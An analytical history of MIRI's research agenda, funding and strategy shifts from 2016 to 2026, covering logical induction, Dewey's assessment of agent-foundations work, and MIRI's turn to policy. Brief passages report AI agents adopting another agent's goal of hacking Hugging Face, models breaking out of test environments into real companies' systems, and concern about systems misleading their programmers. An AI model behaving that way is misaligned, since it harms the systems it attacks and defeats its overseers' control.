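Open Philanthropy reasoned in part that it might be wrong. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring in researchers who would not otherwise work on AI risk, and it valued having some people look for ways standard approaches could fail.

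Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI credit for writing in depth about the value alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention to it. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. But Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. The grant is therefore evidence for the claim in *Why Now Matters* that MIRI's people had been thinking about alignment for a long time, but it is weak evidence for the value of the research that Soares had asked donors to fund.

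### Logical induction

MIRI published the confidential result in September 2016 in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which illustrates the problem of logical uncertainty with a digit of pi. If the 87,653rd decimal digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a perfect reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The proposed solution treats probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. A slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner has to set prices so that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*.

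Suppose a reasoner prices shares in many claims, each saying that some distant digit of pi is a 7, at 50 cents. Each share pays $1 if its claim is true. A trader could sell one share in every claim and pay out on about one in ten, gaining an average of 40 cents a share, and could repeat this forever. To prevent this, the price has to settle near 10 cents and stay there until someone computes the digit, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits better. The digits must be extremely far out, because a trader could otherwise compute them in time. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) therefore uses positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows very fast.

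The same condition makes a reasoner learn from patterns. If a brilliant mathematician's conjectures keep turning out to be true, the reasoner assigns higher probabilities to the latest ones well before anyone has proved them. A logical inductor also learns to trust its own future beliefs. Conditional on later considering a statement likely, it considers the statement roughly that likely now. This is a probabilistic version of the self-trust that Gödel's theorem rules out for formal proof, so it is progress on the agenda's problem of trusting a successor.

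Logical induction also explains why MIRI had valued two papers that the reviewers disliked. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method for respecting logical relationships between statements, and *Asymptotic Convergence* gave one for learning how often similar statements are true. Soares agreed that neither was especially compelling alone. MIRI was surprised that the simple methods could not be combined, and Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to combine them.

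The practical objections remain. Garrabrant and colleagues called their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees apply in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), appeared in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. Mathematicians still cite the idea. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) offers it as one way for an AI agent to estimate what another program will do before the agent can prove the answer. This continued use makes the idea a lasting contribution to theory, but it is not yet evidence that the idea makes AI systems safer.

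### The larger grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. That is $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had declined to give in 2016. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that the increase was conditional on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere.

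Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI. First, an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had by then made several other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

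Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research after weighing its advisers' views, but it now thought the case was much stronger that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A long shot can meet that standard, and one enthusiastic review is limited evidence when a funder has consulted many people. The review improved the case for MIRI's technical quality more than the case for its relevance, which had been the more serious doubt in 2016. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy granted another $2,652,500 over two years and said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

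### Dewey's 10 percent

Dewey published a more detailed assessment in 2017, before the larger grant. It covered only highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which comprises the first four topics of MIRI's agenda.

Dewey summarized MIRI's case as an argument that advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and that at some point people may no longer be able to correct it. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, its designers will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. Designers should therefore understand what they are doing at a basic level before they build the AI. Dewey said he had often struggled to get a clear argument from his conversations with MIRI, and that this was the most compelling one he had found.

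He agreed that AIXI and standard decision theory were unsatisfactory. But he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, and he thought such axioms might be too demanding to apply. He also thought that if HRAD were very promising, more AI researchers would support it. For these reasons, he gave about a 20 percent chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if they did little other alignment research.

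Dewey did not consider the lack of supporters conclusive. He believed that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed mainly to social barriers and poor communication. A few philosophers who had examined that work closely had persuaded him of its quality. But the people who had closely examined HRAD as a contribution to AI were his own advisers, and they were mostly unpersuaded.

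His estimate fell to about 10 percent once he took other research into account. He preferred an approach based on Christiano's ideas, training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. He still considered 10 percent enough to support some HRAD work, since few other people would fund it. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this work and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

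Soares replied that Dewey's summary was decent, but he changed the step about minor mistakes. He worried about early design choices that seem small but later make a system very hard to align. He compared them to the 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He also thought a serious flaw was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to leave developers with a system that did not work, or one they could see was misaligned but could not fix in a reasonable time.

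Dewey asked for an example of a foreseeable failure that HRAD would address. Soares listed several kinds, including systems that have reasons to mislead their programmers, but said that research problems usually did not correspond to individual failures. MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure at once. This is a coherent case for basic science, but it left a funder with almost no intermediate results for judging whether the research was working.

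### Four arguments for the same research

Five years later, people still disagreed about what HRAD was supposed to achieve. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separated four arguments that supporters and critics had often confused with one another.

| Argument | What HRAD would provide | A main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, with no claim that HRAD is the top priority | The knowledge might speed up AI capabilities |
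| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, without which alignment is hopeless | Other safety research also clarifies concepts, and vague ones may not help engineers |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory |
| Prediction | A theory that roughly predicts how any AI will behave, however people built it | The same, for a much more demanding theory |

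The difference between the last two matters a great deal now that companies build AI by training neural networks. A theory for building an AI from the ground up helps only if somebody builds one that way, but a theory that predicts how any AI will behave would also apply to existing networks. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, though they thought critics such as Dewey seemed to attribute it to MIRI. They classified Soares's reply to Dewey as a deconfusion argument.

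Dewey and Soares were partly discussing different claims. Dewey asked whether engineers could apply the finished theory, while Soares mostly argued that it would help people think more clearly. MIRI is partly responsible for the confusion, because its supporters had sometimes used several of these arguments without saying which was the main one.

The 2016 reviewers could find gaps in a proof, identify earlier work that MIRI had missed, and estimate how hard a result was to obtain. But they could not have settled whether clearer concepts will prevent a disaster decades later, because that depends on how people build AI and what goes wrong with it, which expertise in computer science only partly helps to predict.

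### Training on human feedback

Dewey had said it would be very surprising if learning from humans, his preferred alternative, did not apply to early advanced AI, and he was right. Companies now routinely train language models on examples written by people and on people's ratings of the models' answers, while HRAD has had no comparable use.

But he had hoped for more than useful behaviour. He argued that if people could be confident that a system had learned to reason in ways they approve of, it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that humans endorsed. Rating a model's answers does not provide that confidence, because a good answer can come from reasoning that nobody has checked. Levine writes that often even engineers can understand how a current AI thinks only by reading the text it produces while reasoning, and that newer models increasingly reason without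 such text. He also describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another agent's goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, though no human had given them that goal.

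## How MIRI's strategy changed from 2016 to 2026

MIRI kept a team working on Agent Foundations until 2024, but the organization's leaders had moved on to other projects long before. In 2016 they added a second agenda on systems built with machine learning, which included problems such as how a system could pursue a goal without taking it to extremes. In 2017 they began a line of research that involved more engineering and became MIRI's largest project. By 2024 their priority was persuading governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI.

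### A replacement for gradient descent

MIRI (2018) described the 2017 project in an update under Soares's name. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors. MIRI wanted a method as widely useful as gradient descent, but whose workings people could follow from the start. Its staff wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their ideas quickly. Good engineers could now contribute, whereas MIRI had previously known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician.

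Soares did not expect the new methods to compete with ordinary machine learning in speed or efficiency, and said they were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". He wanted what he called deconfusion, which meant learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave infinity as an example. At ten, he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but Georg Cantor and others later worked out better concepts, which an ordinary student can now learn.

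Soares thought alignment researchers were in a similar position. A program that reasons only about a Go board has no reason to take over the world, however much computing power it has, while a system that reasons about the real world might. But he could not say exactly what the difference was. Accuracy does not explain it, because a hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is still reasoning about the real world, despite being badly wrong about it.

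He worried that developers could reach AGI without clearing up such questions, because evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people still invented birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a capable system whose goals differ from the ones its developers trained it for.

This fear is reasonable, but the project was narrower than the one Soares described in 2015, when he promised tools that would make AI safer whatever its architecture. A replacement for gradient descent helps only if developers adopt it, and they had little reason to adopt a method that was worse at ordinary tasks.

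### Research in private

In the same update, MIRI announced that it would no longer disclose its research by default. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, later explained in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI feared publishing would speed up progress towards superintelligence. A better understanding of optimisation might help people build stronger optimisers.

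MIRI had been cautious before. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, who wrote that it had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, even though the result involved no practical engineering. She added that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

The policy made the research even harder for donors to judge. Soares conceded that people would have to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations, and the policy kept outsiders from examining most of those arguments.

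Secrecy also had costs for the researchers. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, agreed that some work should be secret, but he felt somewhat burned out by it. He thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research significantly, though some of his colleagues disagreed. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers got a good enough result, but Demski never quite knew what that would be.

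### "Largely failed"

In December 2020, MIRI (2020) reported that the 2017 project had made limited progress. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began new experiments.

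Soares was not judging Agent Foundations, which other researchers had been pursuing in parallel. MIRI chose two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. The other was Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which models reasoning when the truth may not be among the reasoner's hypotheses. Both are attempts to fix weaknesses of idealised agents such as AIXI.

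MIRI's research leaders were no more hopeful about other people's approaches than before. They spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, while individual researchers continued with smaller projects. Spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest, to $5.4 million in 2022.

### The turn to policy

MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI made the change because its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president.

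The pessimism came partly from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected. The hope came from the public reaction. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

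MIRI still considered policy very unlikely to prevent a disaster, but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of. One staff member recorded a partial dissent, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that MIRI should do more to support regulation, for example by working on safety standards.

MIRI's new aim, stated in its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024), was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI did not plan to ask for less in the hope of a compromise, because it believed that nothing less would be enough.

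### What happened to the Agent Foundations team

The Agent Foundations researchers left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to *MIRI updates*, a newsletter from that summer, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time, given how quickly AI was advancing. MIRI's leaders praised the team's "stellar work" and considered giving it a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways.

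Garrabrant and others planned to continue as independent researchers. Demski wrote that he had been unemployed for just over a month and had no funding yet, so he had set up a page where readers could support him with monthly payments. He intended to keep studying when one intelligent system can trust another, including a future version of itself. This is the successor problem from MIRI's first agenda. The *ALTER Israel 2024 Mid-Year Update* (2024) reports that Appel found a position at ALTER-US, which supports mathematical work on AI safety.

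On LessWrong, a commenter asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor the Agent Foundations team. The commenter argued that the benefit of a pause is the time it gives to solve alignment, so people who want a pause should also want somebody working on the solution. The commenter also wondered if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute needed a new name, now that it wanted to ban machine intelligence research. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and considered Agent Foundations worthwhile on balance, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves.

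Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision and changed their mind after talking to the team. Researchers in a separate organisation could raise their own money and set their own agenda, which seemed healthier than working for people who did not believe in the project. That is plausible, but it also means that by mid-2024 MIRI no longer wanted to fund the research it had asked donors to pay for.

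### The book, the treaty and the budget

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) acknowledged that journalists' reactions were often polarised. It also said that members of the US Congress had told its staff that the book influenced their thinking, but that it was too early to know whether they would act.

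MIRI's technical governance team works out what a halt would involve. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared several courses the world could take, including light regulation much like today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. They concluded that every course except building the ability to halt AI development, and then halting it, carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted terms that would stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI systems.

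Near the end of 2025, MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year. Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million.

| Budget category for 2026 | Projected amount | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | $3.2 million | Communications |
| Operations | $2.6 million | Administration and running costs |
| Research | $2.3 million | Mostly governance research |

MIRI continued to support "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", so the "Research" line no longer means what a donor would have assumed in 2015.

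MIRI asked donors for $6 million at the end of 2025, in its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives the total as $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant. About 350 people gave, 195 of them for the first time. MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune had largely funded Open Philanthropy, and its reserves roughly tripled.

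The communications team had about seven full-time members in December 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky. A summary of *MIRI Newsletter 125*, from March 2026, reports that the team grew from five people to thirteen. Its writers now also run AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. In *Announcing* (2026), the newsletter that introduced the service, MIRI says it hopes readers who come for those subjects will become more open to its views on the long-term risks. The same newsletter lists six new papers by the governance team and an op-ed calling on the US government to lead a global halt. MIRI's position had not softened by late 2026, when it was publishing memos on Chinese statements about AI governance and on whether people could simply switch off a rogue agent.

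### Comparison with the promises of 2015

In 2015 Soares considered the political side of AI important but left it to other organisations, and MIRI had given up most of its outreach two years earlier. MIRI now spends more on outreach than on anything else. One LessWrong commenter wondered how much influence MIRI might have had if it had never sold the Singularity Summit. Nobody can know, but any lost influence was a cost of the old strategy that Soares did not discuss in 2015.

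The non-disclosure policy is harder to reconcile with Soares's promise to donors of basic tools for every developer. In 2018 he still hoped to pass MIRI's understanding on to the people who would need it before they built AGI. But developers cannot use a tool they have not seen, and Demski's account suggests that even people inside MIRI did not know how it would share its work with them. Sabien thought critics exaggerated the secrecy. He said MIRI was reluctant to publish full lists of its projects and costs because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because of secrecy.

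Soares had also said that MIRI's researchers would not switch problems to win a grant or because a grant had run out. Strictly speaking, MIRI seems to have kept that promise. It changed direction in 2017, 2020 and 2023 because its leaders changed their minds about what would work, and the last change put its funding at risk, since MIRI did not know whether its old donors would pay for policy work. The Agent Foundations work also lasted about a decade. But a donor who took the promise to mean that MIRI would keep working on its problems until it solved them would have been disappointed.

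The claim that almost nobody outside MIRI worked on alignment full-time is now out of date. The leading AI companies have alignment teams, and Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher in 2020, is an alignment research lead at Anthropic. Christiano became head of AI safety at a US government institute in 2024. However, OpenAI disbanded its alignment team in 2024, about a year after setting it up to solve alignment within four years. Jan Leike, one of its departing leaders, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

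MIRI does not think this growth has solved its problem. It thinks most alignment research avoids the central difficulties or assumes them away, and MIRI (2024) judged that the work had gone "far too slowly", both at MIRI and elsewhere. Some people at the companies partly agree. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call their safety work fake, but he thought it was inadequate to the pressure they were under. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports Hubinger's response that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying that the field had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

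They support MIRI's view that the problem remains unsolved, but none of them said that MIRI's old mathematics would have worked better. The companies may have found more useful ways to work on the problem without having solved it.

### The ten-year forecast

Soares wrote in August 2015 that he expected smarter-than-human AI this century, but not within a decade. He was right about the decade. In August 2025, MIRI still treated smarter-than-human AI as something researchers might develop "this decade", and that December it wrote that superintelligence did not exist yet.

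AI had still advanced enormously. By August 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots that could write working software. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous unsolved math problem associated with Paul Erdős, and the attack on Hugging Face was one of several in which models broke out of test environments and into real companies' systems.

MIRI had come to expect AGI sooner well before then. In autumn 2023, it polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median estimate was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, with one person expecting it to take 52. In October 2026, Soares said that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. The headline is consistent with the 2015 forecast, because someone who expects superintelligence after ten years but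 before retirement age has a reason to stop saving for retirement.

The forecast was correct but fairly easy, since few AI researchers in 2015 would have predicted anything faster. It matters more because it shows how much time MIRI thought it had. Soares was fairly confident that the research would have ten years, and it had that long, or nearly, before MIRI stopped paying for most of it.

### New evidence or a bad bet?

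MIRI says it changed its strategy in response to new evidence that AI was advancing quickly, alignment research was not, and the public was willing to listen. Sabien also defended the earlier decisions, though he stressed that he was giving his own opinion. He called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because the team had done a lot of good research and its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency among people who work on AI. He said a later research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had produced essentially nothing but was still "absolutely the right bet".

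A bet can be worth making even if it fails. But if only success counts as evidence of whether MIRI chose well, we need another way to judge the odds it accepted. Sabien said that MIRI's estimates of its projects' chances seemed pretty well calibrated, but he gave no figures. The nearest outside estimate is Dewey's 10 percent for highly reliable agent design.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum were less forgiving. One commenter, Yarrow, wrote that in about 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still expected symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, to beat deep learning as a route to AGI, and that he had never explained why he changed his mind. Yarrow later corrected some of the recollections in that comment, so the dates may be unreliable. Yarrow also quoted the writer Clara Collier, who argued in a review of the 2025 book that modern AI is completely different from what Yudkowsky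 had imagined in 2008, but "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". Another commenter said it was reasonable to trust MIRI less because of its poor record of prediction.

Sabien answered that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been crucial. He compared the situation to playing against the chess program Stockfish, which will predictably win even though its moves are hard to predict. Yudkowsky had believed alignment would be hard even for a system whose parts people thoroughly understood. Deep learning made it harder, because people do not understand the systems it produces.

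This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's warning but a much weaker one of its research. The danger may not depend on how people build AI, but the value of a particular research plan does. MIRI spent years looking for an alternative to gradient descent while AI companies kept improving systems trained with it. To that extent, the critics are right that MIRI misjudged where AI was going, even if it was right about the risk.

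Most of this history comes from MIRI's own documents, which are good evidence for its dates, budgets and decisions, and fairly trustworthy where they embarrass it, as when Soares told supporters that the main project had largely failed. They don't establish whether the unpublished research was any good or why the published research ended. When MIRI announced the team's departure, readers on LessWrong asked for a proper postmortem of Agent Foundations. MIRI said in 2024 that it ended the work because AI was advancing too quickly for it to produce useful results in time. But MIRI ended its support only about a year before the end of the decade in which Soares had not expected smarter-than-human AI, and its researchers' median estimate then left several more years. The slow progress of the research therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the speed of AI development.
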